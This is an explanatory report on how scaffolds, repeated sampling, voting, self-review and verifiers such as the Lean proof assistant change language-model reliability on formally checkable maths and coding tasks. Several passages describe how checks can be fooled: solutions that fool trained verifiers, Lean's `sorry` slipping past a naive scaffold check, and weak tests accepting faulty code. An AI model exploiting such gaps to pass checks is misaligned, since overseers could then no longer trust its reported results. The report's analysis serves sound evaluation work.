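# How scaffolds and verifiers change the reliability of frontier language models on formally checkable tasks

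## What are a scaffold, a verifier and a formally checkable task?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Most people use one through other software, which passes on their question, may let the model run code or look things up, and returns the reply. A model's score on a set of mathematics problems measures the model and this software together. The score depends on how many attempts the software allows, what it keeps in memory between them, and whether anything checks an answer before the user sees it. The "reliability" of such a system can mean how many of the problems it solves or what share of the answers it gives are right, and a change that improves one can hurt the other.

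In this report, the base model is the trained model without the software around it, though elsewhere the phrase often means a model not yet trained to follow instructions. A base model has no memory between calls and stops after one reply. It can request a calculator, but other software has to run the calculator and return the result. That software is the scaffold, which many people call a harness. Definitions of the two words vary. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, uses "scaffolding" for the instructions, tool descriptions and memory that the model works from, and "harness" for the loop that calls the model and determines when to stop. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues treat the words as synonyms for the software that turns a model into an agent, a system that acts in steps. In this broad sense, a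 scaffold calls the model, supplies its tools and memory, and controls what happens to its output.

In default deployment, an ordinary user, or a programmer calling the model from other software, sends it one query with the provider's standard settings and no added checking. Evaluators, however, often want to know the best that the model can do, and finding that out is called elicitation. METR (2024), an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI models, advised evaluators to provide "the best available scaffolding + tooling", which should at a minimum include the use of a command line.

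### One problem, handled three ways

A task is formally checkable if a program can accept or reject an answer by fixed rules. One example is finding the smallest positive whole number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, 3 when divided by 5, and 2 when divided by 7. A program can check the answer, 23, by computing the three remainders and confirming that no smaller positive whole number has the same ones.

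Suppose a model, asked once, answers 53. That number has the right remainders when divided by 3 and 5, but the wrong remainder, 4, when divided by 7. In default deployment the process ends there, and the user gets a wrong answer.

A scaffold could instead send the 53 back to the model and ask it to look for mistakes. The model may redo the division by 7 and correct its answer, or it may approve the 53. In other cases, it may abandon a correct answer. Revising its own answer in this way is called self-correction, and in this version the model can use only the question and its own earlier text.

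The third arrangement puts a program between the model and the user. The program rejects 53 and returns an error message: the remainder on division by 7 is 4 and should be 2. The scaffold appends this message to the text so far and calls the model again. The model proposes 23, the program accepts it, and the scaffold releases it. This is also self-correction, but it uses information from outside the model. The whole process counts as one rollout, although it includes two calls to the model and two runs of the program. If the attempts had run out before the program accepted an answer, the scaffold would have had to either release the last attempt anyway or abstain, which means giving no answer.

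A verifier is anything that accepts or rejects a candidate answer. The remainder program is one, and so is the model when it reviews its own answer of 53. A verifier can accept a wrong answer (false acceptance) or reject a right one (false rejection). How often it makes each error, and what its approval certifies, vary greatly with the kind of check.

### The strictest check: Lean

A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by its logical rules. The proofs it accepts are formal proofs, which Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes as having passed an exhaustive check at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Mathematicians have several proof assistants to choose from. The most popular among them is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013.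 A complete theorem in Lean can fit on two lines:

```
theorem one_plus_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := by
  rfl
```

The first line gives the theorem's name and, after the colon, its statement. The proof comes after `by`. Here it is `rfl`, short for "reflexivity", which is a tactic, or a command that builds a proof automatically. In this case it computes both sides and finds the same value. If someone changes the 2 to a 3, the file no longer compiles. The tutorial *Proofs* shows the resulting error message, which gives the line and column of the failure, reports that `1 + 1` "is not definitionally equal to" 3, and displays the unproved goal. A scaffold can return such a message directly to a model.

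Users don't have to trust the tactic, because a separate component called the kernel checks its output. That output is a proof term, which is the argument written out in Lean's underlying logical language, and the kernel checks whether it proves the statement. A faulty tactic can therefore cause a confusing error message at worst, not a false theorem, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Proofs*. The same applies when a language model takes the tactic's place, since the kernel checks only the resulting proof, however the model found it. Lean's design keeps the kernel small for this reason. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that it is small enough for outsiders to write their own version and check the same proof with independent code. The kernel is still software and can have bugs. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) describes a flaw, since fixed,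 that had let the kernel accept a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem in number theory.

Lean proofs usually build on mathlib, a shared library that by Hales's count holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. Before Lean can check ordinary mathematics, someone has to formalise it, which means translating the statement or proof into Lean's language. Formalisation used to be slow manual work. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on how densely spheres can pack, took about 20 work-years. Hales dates the arrival of practical formalisation by AI to 2026.

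One feature of Lean matters a good deal for anyone who automates the check. This file also compiles:

```
theorem one_plus_one_is_three : 1 + 1 = 3 := by
  sorry
```

The word `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. It closes any goal, true or false, so an author can outline a long argument and fill the gaps later. Lean prints a warning when a proof contains it. Mathlib Manual's *Control flow* describes a second way to catch it, the command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those used in earlier lemmas. A `sorry` appears in that list as `sorryAx`. In the editor, Lean marks a proved theorem with blue ticks, but The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* notes that the ticks appear even if the theorem relies on an earlier lemma whose own proof is a `sorry`. A scaffold that checks only whether the latest theorem produced errors or warnings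 can therefore accept an incomplete proof.

A clean pass shows that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, but not that the statement matches what the mathematician meant. Kevin Buzzard stresses this in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), using a plausible two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false because it lets the variables be zero.

### Looser checks

Many mathematics benchmarks ask for a number and compare it with a stored answer, without checking a proof. If the stored answer is correct, an exact match shows that the model's final answer is correct, but not that its reasoning is sound. In the remainder puzzle, a model can reach 23 by a sound method, by two mistakes that cancel, or by a lucky guess, and it passes in all three cases. The comparison also requires a known answer, so it cannot be used on an open problem.

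A test program or simulator checks a candidate by trying it out, so it needs no stored answer. For software, this usually means running the code on a set of cases. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports, passes a repair only if it makes the failing tests succeed and breaks none of the others, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes. Passing shows that the candidate behaved correctly on the cases the tests include. A program can cover the small remainder puzzle completely, but a careless author could still leave out the search through smaller numbers. The check would then pass 128, which has all three remainders but isn't the smallest number that does. Tests can also be too strict. Anthropic gives the example of a task that asks for a script without naming a file path, while the tests look for it in one particular place. The tests would falsely reject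 a good script saved elsewhere.

A language model can also serve as the verifier, and is then called a language-model judge. It can read a proof in ordinary English, follow a list of marking criteria and comment on a gap in the argument, none of which an exact comparison can do. Its approval shows only that this model, with this prompt, accepted the answer on this occasion. Anthropic notes that such judges can give different verdicts on the same material from one run to the next, and that their accuracy has to be calibrated against human graders. Unlike a formal check, a judge can be wrong about whether an answer meets the stated rules, even when the rules are clear.

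### The check in the loop and the grader

The timing of a check matters as much as its strictness. A check in the loop runs before the final answer, and the model sees its result or the scaffold acts on it. A grader runs afterwards to produce a score, so it cannot affect the answer. In Anthropic's terms, the software that lets the model act is the "agent harness", and the software that sets the tasks, records the runs and grades the outputs is the "evaluation harness".

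The same program can be a check in the loop or a grader. AXLE's *verify proof*, a checking tool for Lean, takes a theorem statement with `sorry` in place of the proof and a candidate file that is supposed to supply the proof. A scaffold can call the tool after each attempt and pass the errors to the model, or an examiner can call it once to grade the system's final submission.

Using exact comparison with a stored answer both inside the scaffold and for grading would make the test meaningless. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a scaffold with unlimited checks could find it by counting upwards, without a model. A proof checker in the loop reveals much less, because knowing that a proof failed does not supply one that works. But if the same program also does the grading, any answer that passed in the loop will normally pass again, so grading cannot expose answers the checker wrongly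 accepted.

The final check on a proof from an untrusted source should be stricter than the check marks shown in an editor. The Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious ones, and recommends checking both with a tool called comparator. A trusted person first writes a challenge file containing the theorem statements without proofs. Comparator then confirms that the submission proves exactly those statements, with the same definitions, that it uses only permitted axioms, and that each chosen kernel accepts it.

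### Measuring the result

Suppose a model makes three independent attempts at each of ten problems. Three systems use this model. System A is the default deployment and releases the first attempt. System B shows the first attempt to a language-model judge and abstains if the judge rejects it. System C checks up to three attempts with a program that makes no errors, releases the first one that passes, and abstains if none does.

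| Problem | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | A releases | B releases | C releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | right | right | right |
| 2 | right | right | wrong | right | right | right |
| 3 | right | wrong | right | right | right | right |
| 4 | right | right | right | right | right | right |
| 5 | right | wrong | wrong | right | nothing | right |
| 6 | right | right | right | right | nothing | right |
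| 7 | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | nothing | right |
| 8 | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | nothing | right |
| 9 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | nothing | nothing |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | nothing |
| **Solve rate** | | | | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| **Precision** | | | | 60% | 80% | 100% |

The solve rate is the share of all problems that a system answers correctly. Precision is the share of released answers that are right. System A always answers, so its solve rate and precision are both 60%. The judge in system B blocks three of the four wrong answers, but it also blocks the right answers to problems 5 and 6 and lets through the wrong answer to problem 10. This raises precision to 80% and lowers the solve rate to 40%. Whether B is more reliable than A depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

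A third measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k independent attempts is right, whether or not that attempt is the one released. Here pass@1, taken from the first attempts, is 60%, and pass@3 is 80%, since the model fails all three attempts only on problems 9 and 10. System C's solve rate is also 80% because its checker identifies which attempt to release. Without a checker, a user with the same three attempts would have a mixture of right and wrong answers on five of the ten problems. Anthropic also defines a stricter measure, pass^k, as the probability that all k attempts succeed. All three attempts succeed only on problems 1, 4 and 6, so pass^3 is 30% in this table.

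Examiners can penalize wrong answers. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, introduced negative marks in its third round so that giving no answer would score higher than giving an incorrect one. With one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for none, system A would score 2 and system B would score 3, although B solves fewer problems. Precision alone does not penalize unanswered problems, so a system that solved problem 1 and left the other nine unanswered would have a precision of 100% and a solve rate of 10%.

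## Why can checking make an unreliable model more reliable?

In the ten-problem example, giving the same model up to three attempts and a perfect checker raised its solve rate from 60% to 80%. Checking helps when a right answer is easier to recognise than to produce.

Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the other attempts. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k. With a perfect verifier, the scaffold solves the problem unless every attempt fails, so its chance of success is

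1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that is right one time in twenty needs 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one right answer. A scaffold that stops at the first success will usually need far fewer, because the first right answer takes 20 attempts on average.

### A verifier that makes mistakes

Now let the verifier accept right answers with probability t and wrong answers with probability f. An attempt is both right and accepted with probability pt, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. If the scaffold releases the first answer that the verifier accepts, that answer is right with probability

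pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

When p is again 0.05, wrong answers are 19 times as common as right ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, a verifier that accepts every right answer and only 5% of wrong ones would accept 50 right answers and about 48 wrong ones, so an accepted answer would be right only 51% of the time.

More attempts do not raise this figure, because k does not appear in the formula. They only make the scaffold more likely to release an answer. With a limit of ten attempts, the scaffold gives a right answer 33% of the time, a wrong answer 31% of the time, and no answer the rest of the time. With a limit of 59, it almost always gives an answer, and is wrong nearly half the time.

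| Chance of success per attempt (p) | Attempts for a 95% chance of success, perfect verifier | Chance that an accepted answer is right, if t = 1 and f = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 95% |
| 20% | 14 | 83% |
| 5% | 59 | 51% |
| 1% | 299 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2% |

The verifier is the same in every row of the last column. False acceptances reduce reliability most on hard problems because the verifier checks many wrong answers there for each right one. f would have to fall from 5% to below 0.3% to raise the 51% to 95%. False rejections do less harm. If f is zero, a verifier that rejects half of all right answers only doubles the average number of attempts.

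### The first trained verifiers

A new school word problem has no stored answer to compare with, so something else has to judge the solutions. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a model to do this. They collected 8,500 such problems in a dataset called GSM8K and trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to write solutions. They then generated 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution by whether its final number was correct, and trained a second model to predict the label. On new problems, the scaffold generated 100 solutions and returned the one that the second model scored as most likely to be correct. This improved results about as much as making the model 30 times larger. *TinyGSM* (2023) later reported a similar benefit for a much smaller model, whose GSM8K score rose from 68.2% to 81.5% with a trained verifier.

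Cobbe and colleagues also found that accuracy rose as the scaffold generated up to 400 solutions per problem, then began to fall. Their verifier ranked the solutions instead of accepting or rejecting each one, so every extra solution was another chance for a wrong one to rank first. They attributed the decline to "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier".

### Majority voting

A scaffold can also choose among answers without a verifier. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) generated 40 solutions to each problem and chose the most common final answer. This raised the GSM8K score of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% without further training.

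Voting relies on wrong answers being scattered. Mistakes in a sum can lead to many different numbers, while correct solutions all end in the same one. The right answer can therefore win without a majority. With 30% of the votes, it wins if no wrong answer gets more than 10%. Voting also requires comparing answers, which is simple for numbers but much harder for written proofs.

Adding votes makes the majority more likely to match the model's most common answer, so voting lowers accuracy when that answer is wrong. Suppose there are only two possible answers. If each vote is right 60% of the time, a majority of 101 votes is right about 98% of the time, but that falls to about 2% if each vote is right only 40% of the time.

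*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) gives an example from the AIME, an American school competition with whole-number answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro generated 200 solutions to one problem. The answer 1 came up 124 times and the correct answer, 601, came up once, so voting had no real chance of finding it. On the exam as a whole, 10,000 votes per problem gave the same accuracy as 50. When the same model scored the 200 solutions one by one, the single correct solution got the highest score, but this example doesn't show how often models can identify their own correct answers.

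### Thousands of attempts

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, took repeated sampling much further, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

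These are pass@k figures, and the benchmark's own tests identified the successes. Brown and colleagues had no automatic check to use inside the scaffold for MATH, a set of competition problems, and extra attempts there did little to improve the accuracy of the chosen answers. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, pass@k for Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. When majority voting or a trained scoring model chose the answer, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

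Even with perfect checking, pass@k across a benchmark rises more slowly than the formula gives for the average p. Suppose p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the problems, so that the average is 50%. Then pass@k is k/(k + 1), and reaching 99% takes 99 attempts, compared with seven if every problem had p = 0.5. The easy problems are solved in the first few attempts, and most of the later attempts go to problems where p is tiny.

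Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in Brown and colleagues' data on 128 MATH problems. On each problem, the chance of having no right answer shrank by a constant factor with each extra attempt, as the formula predicts. But the average over all the problems followed a power law, in which each doubling of the attempts shrinks the shortfall by a constant factor. They showed that a small group of problems with very low p is enough to cause the difference.

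Differences in difficulty do more harm when the verifier is imperfect. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied this with short Python exercises from the HumanEval benchmark. It used the benchmark's original tests to accept or reject solutions, and a larger set of tests to grade them. One exercise asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution also cut off everything after the decimal point, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Weaker models produced more of these false acceptances. For many of them, even unlimited attempts would have left the accepted solutions less accurate than a single attempt by GPT-4o.

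The paper explains the effect with a simple model, using values estimated for Llama 3.1 8B. An attempt has a 0.87 chance of being right on easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and a 0.13 chance on hard tasks, which make up the other 42%. The verifier accepts every right answer and a quarter of the wrong ones. Answers accepted on the first attempt are right 84% of the time, compared with 58% on the second and 42% on the third, because by then nearly all the tasks without an accepted answer are hard. A scaffold that makes one attempt has a solve rate of 56% and a precision of 84%. With unlimited attempts, it eventually releases an answer for every task, so its solve rate and precision are both 72%.

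So the extra attempts make the system more reliable in one sense and less reliable in the other. If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, this scaffold should stop after two attempts. In the experiments, when the penalty was four times the reward, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared.

### Checking every step

A long task can fail at any of its steps. If each of 100 steps succeeds 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds only 37% of the time. If the scaffold catches every error and retries the failed step once, a step fails only when both tries fail. That happens one time in 10,000, so the whole task succeeds 99% of the time.

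A perfect check on the finished chain could also reach 99% if the scaffold allowed up to 11 complete attempts. It would run about 270 steps on average, compared with 101 when each step is checked. The gap widens quickly as the chain grows. At 1,000 steps, about one complete attempt in 23,000 succeeds, while catching and retrying each error still gives a 90% success rate.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to the Tower of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. The player of this puzzle moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. When asked to write out a whole solution, leading models of the time could handle five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

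The scaffold, called MAKER, used a separate call for every move. The model received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the new position. *LEAD* (2026), which tests a similar one-step method, points out that dropping the history keeps errors from building up in the text the model reads. A wrong position would still carry over to the next call, so each step has to be right before the scaffold moves on.

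MAKER had no program to check whether a move was correct. It sampled answers to each step until one was ahead of every other by k votes. If all the wrong votes go to a single rival, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

as long as p is above one half. With an error rate of one in 1,000, a lead of two votes at every step would give a 35% chance of finishing the puzzle without a mistake. A lead of three would give 99.9%. The authors used a lead of three with GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model, and it completed the puzzle without an error.

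Voting on larger pieces of the task would have cost far more. Two samples of a long series of moves rarely match exactly, and the authors calculated that the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of moves in each piece.

The result shows that a scaffold can make a model follow a known procedure almost indefinitely. It does not show that the model could have found the procedure, because the prompt contained the strategy. A short program can also solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge both points and leave open which other tasks can be divided into steps this small.

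### When more attempts do not help

All these formulas assume that attempts are independent, which depends partly on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. At a temperature of zero, a model tends to give the same answer each time, so 59 attempts are worth little more than one. Training can also reduce variety. When Cobbe and colleagues trained their model for longer, its single guesses improved, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 guesses fell.

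Models also get some questions wrong repeatedly. A trial for MAKER ran 10,000 steps twice, and no step went wrong both times. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two of the full million steps. The number was much higher when the software accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. MAKER discarded such answers, which removed some of the repeated errors. Even so, one step took 18 rounds of voting. In the published wrong answers for that step, the model had read a list of disks from the wrong end and taken the bottom disk for the top one. If it had done so more than half the time, voting would probably have settled on the wrong move.

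A verifier can also repeat its mistakes. However often the scaffold runs HumanEval's original tests, they will accept the solution that cuts off decimals. The value of f is an average over many answers, but it can be 100% for a particular wrong answer.

Finally, p may be zero, or so small that it makes no practical difference. Brown and colleagues gave eight models from the Pythia family 10,000 attempts at each CodeContests problem, and none of them solved a single one. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) collects 41 school-level competition problems that 11 small open models all failed to solve, each with 1,024 attempts per problem. Those failures cannot prove that p is zero, because a model with p = 0.3% would still fail all 1,024 attempts about one time in twenty. The problems were solvable, since *MATH-Beyond* includes only those for which a stronger model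 had reproduced the stored answer. A scaffold that only repeats the question will not solve such problems in practice. It has to raise p, for example by switching to a better model, returning an error message or dividing the problem into smaller steps.

A faulty check can make p look like zero. Given 10,000 attempts at each of 128 GSM8K problems, Llama-3-70B-Instruct matched the stored answer at least once on all but one, and Brown and colleagues found that the stored answer to that problem was wrong. Mayilvahanan and colleagues describe answer checkers that reject the reply "C" to a multiple-choice question because the stored answer is "C)1000". In such cases t is zero, and the scaffold rejects right answers until its attempts run out.

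## Can a model find its own errors without outside help?

When a scaffold asks a model to review its own answer without a program to test it, the outcome depends on whether the model notices its mistake. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models of the time often did worse after reviewing their answers. Each model answered questions from GSM8K and from CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, then reviewed each answer and answered again with the review in its context.

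| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Up to two reviews, stopping once the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The last column shows how some earlier papers obtained their gains. Their scaffolds compared each answer with the stored correct answer and prompted the model to review its work only if the two differed. The model was never asked to review a right answer, so the reviews could not lower the score. This method requires already having the correct answers, which makes the model's answers unnecessary.

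Huang and colleagues traced other gains to uneven comparisons. One task asked for a text containing all of 20 to 30 given words, but the original prompt did not make clear that every word was required. Coverage rose from 44% to 67% after the model reviewed its text and identified the missing words. When they put the requirement in the first prompt, coverage reached 82% in a single call, and self-correction lowered it to 75%. They also tested debate, in which copies of a model criticise each other's answers. On GSM8K, a debate with nine responses scored 83.0%, while a majority vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%.

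The wording of the review request also affects the result. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that a man who eats two yogurts a day, at four for $5, spends $75 in 30 days. When told to "find problems" with this answer, it reported a mistake in the calculation. More neutral requests did less harm to GPT-4-Turbo, whose GSM8K score fell from 91.5% to between 88% and 91% after one review. That test had only 200 questions, so the smallest of these drops amounts to one question.

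### Repairs and damage

A revision can repair a wrong answer or spoil a right one. If a is the accuracy of the first answers, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and h the share of right answers that it spoils, then accuracy changes by

(1 − a)r − ah

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, uses this identity to explain why accurate models gain so little. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a small model from Microsoft, first answered 1,220 of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems correctly. Revision repaired 27 of its 99 wrong answers and spoiled 31 of the right ones. The repair rate was more than ten times the damage rate, 27% against 2.5%, and the model still lost four problems. (A tight length limit cut off about half of its first attempts, so the counts might differ for unrestricted reasoning.)

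Zhang tested 29 open models and found that automatic revision lowered GSM8K accuracy in 10 of 28 cases. It also produced some very large gains. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0%, even though revision made 19% of its initially correct answers wrong. The starting score of 17.4% is strangely low for school word problems, since the much smaller model in *TinyGSM* had scored 68.2% on them without a verifier.

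Formatting may explain why revision appears to raise accuracy. If the grading software cannot find an answer in the model's first reply, it marks the reply wrong. A second reply that only states the answer more clearly then looks like a correction. In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) separated these cases from readable pairs, in which the software could find an answer in both replies. In five tests of two large models, revision raised measured accuracy by as much as 27.5 points, but the net gain among readable pairs was zero every time. They also made the smaller models state an answer in a fixed format after their original reasoning. In the typical case, this removed 71% of the difference between the apparent effect of revision and its effect on readable pairs. Revision can also look harmful if the software can read the first answer but not the second.

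Some gains from self-correction are harder to explain away. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause of a logical formula holds. Finding a solution can take a long search, but checking one only requires going through the clauses. A second pass raised DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy from 79% to 93% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's from 97% to 100%. No model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the problems. On expert-level multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of all answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, for a net gain of about one percentage point. Self-correction therefore worked best on a task where it is hardly needed, since a scaffold can check a SAT solution without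 error using a few lines of code.

### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before giving a final answer. Developers usually train them with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. The reasoning often contains phrases such as "wait, let me check", so a single response now includes much of the checking that scaffolds once had to prompt for.

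In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can correct errors planted in their own reasoning. They let a model write the start of a solution, had another model insert a mistake such as 15 for 1.5, and made the first model continue as if it had written the mistake itself. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 96.4% to 89.3% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and from 96.4% to 43.1% for Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model. Silver and colleagues caution that a planted mistake may be easier to notice than one the model would make by itself.

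Models are less impressive at correcting natural mistakes. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models and located every point at which the working reached an answer. After the first answer, over 90% of the further checking confirmed the existing answer, and for most models less than 2% of it turned a wrong answer into a right one. This extra checking made up 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

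These results are compatible, because Kang and colleagues counted only changes made after the first complete answer. If a model fixes a slip partway through and then answers correctly, that counts as a correct first answer. They also found that training on solutions with more checking raised accuracy by about 4 points, nearly all of it from better first answers. Reasoning models seem to be much better at fixing errors before they reach an answer than at correcting an answer they have already reached.

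### The self-verification cliff

A model can also judge several of its own attempts and choose one. *The Self-Verification Cliff* (Jain, ICML 2026) measured how much accuracy is lost in that choice. It tested two models from different companies on 86 AIME problems, with eight attempts per problem. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one right answer on 47 problems (54.7%) but picked a right answer on only 36 (41.9%). On the other 11, it had a right answer and chose a wrong one.

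Jain reports that GPT-5.4-mini recovered 36% of its "headroom" and Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43%. If headroom means the gap between the score from a single attempt and the score from perfect selection among eight attempts, the GPT figures imply a single-attempt score of about 35%, or 30 problems. Choosing among its own answers would then have gained the model about six problems, and perfect selection would have gained another eleven. Majority voting did not close the gap either.

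Jain also concludes that the cliff "widens with capability", because the stronger of the two models had the larger gap in percentage points. Two models are too few to establish a trend, especially when they also differ in maker and training. The gap also can't keep widening with capability, since a model that solved every problem on the first attempt would have none. Nor is the absolute gap a good measure of judgement. A model that recovers 36% of 20 points of headroom has a gap of 13 points, while one that recovers 43% of 30 points has a gap of 17, even though it chooses better.

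The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that models do not automatically get better at judging answers as they get better at solving problems. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, found that training a model to solve a task did not make it correspondingly better at checking its own answers to that task. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that stronger models' errors are harder for a checker to detect.

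The size of the gap also depends on how the scaffold has the model judge its solutions. *$V_1$* (2026) had a model compare its solutions in pairs instead of scoring each one alone. On a set of hard problems, this raised accuracy from 40.2% for a single attempt to 63.9%. One reason may be that the checker can see where two solutions disagree, which Zhao and colleagues found is a strong clue to the location of an error. *VeriHarness* (2026) adds that a model reviewing finished work can focus entirely on one doubtful claim. The model has the same knowledge in both roles, but as a checker it can see alternatives that no single attempt had. It is therefore too early to treat Jain's gap as a fixed limit on what a model can do with its own answers.

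### Choosing a different checker

If a model is a poor judge of its own answers, another model might do better. Jain found that using a stronger model from another company as the judge raised the share of right choices by 3.5 percentage points, while using a weaker one lowered it by 2.3. The test had 86 problems, so these changes amount to three more right choices and two fewer.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, made the comparison on a much larger scale, with 37 models from seven families and nine sets of tasks. A family is a series of related models, such as Qwen3 or Llama 3, and they counted versions before and after the final stages of training as separate families. For each solver and verifier they calculated the verifier gain:

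verifier gain = precision of the accepted answers − accuracy of the solver

By the earlier formula for an imperfect verifier, this equals p(1 − p)(t − f) / (pt + (1 − p)f). It is positive only if the verifier is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one.

A verifier's gain is the accuracy of the answers it accepts minus the solver's overall accuracy, and it can be higher for a verifier whose verdicts are less accurate. Suppose a solver is right 90% of the time. A verifier that accepts everything gives the correct verdict 90% of the time, but its gain is zero. A verifier that accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones gives the correct verdict only 80% of the time, but 97% of the answers it accepts are right, a gain of 7 points.

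Lu and colleagues tested verifier gain by running 144 solver-verifier pairs with up to ten attempts per problem, and it predicted which pairs improved most. It is less suitable for forecasting a score. In Stroebl and colleagues' example of easy and hard tasks, the verifier gain is 28 points, but unlimited attempts raise accuracy by only 16 points.

Verifier gain was smallest when models checked their own answers, somewhat larger when they checked answers from other models in the same family, and largest when they checked answers from other families. Better solvers did not gain more from checking their own answers. They wrongly accepted more answers from themselves and other models in their family than weaker solvers did, and slightly fewer from other families. Verifiers also accepted wrong answers more often when their own written solutions were more similar to the solver's.

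This pattern arises partly because verifier gain cannot exceed the solver's error rate. A model that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points from checking itself, but it can add far more when it checks a weak solver from another family. Strong models have also often checked their work already, while writing the solution. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

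*Verification Mirage* (2026) addresses these objections by using only wrong answers. Six models judged the same set of wrong answers to questions about medical images. The analysis controlled for differences in how readily each model accepted answers in general and how convincing its errors were. Each model was still more likely to accept an error if it had made that error itself. The models were not told who wrote each answer, so knowing the author cannot explain the effect. The likely cause is that whatever misled a model the first time misled it again. Knowing that an answer is its own may make a model even less likely to correct it, since *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models reliably corrected errors in text from outside but failed to correct errors in their own output.

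A model can be poor at catching its own errors without being biased toward its own work. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests how well models check difficult mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst at catching errors when the solutions were its own. GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so those errors were probably hard for any checker to find.

Different models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. That rate was only about two percentage points higher when the models came from the same company. A verifier from a second company is therefore only partly independent, and it can also be very lenient. In *SIEVE*, Kim used Gemini 3 Flash Preview to check six smaller models, and in the worst case it accepted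 89.5% of the wrong answers.

### Is checking really easier than solving?

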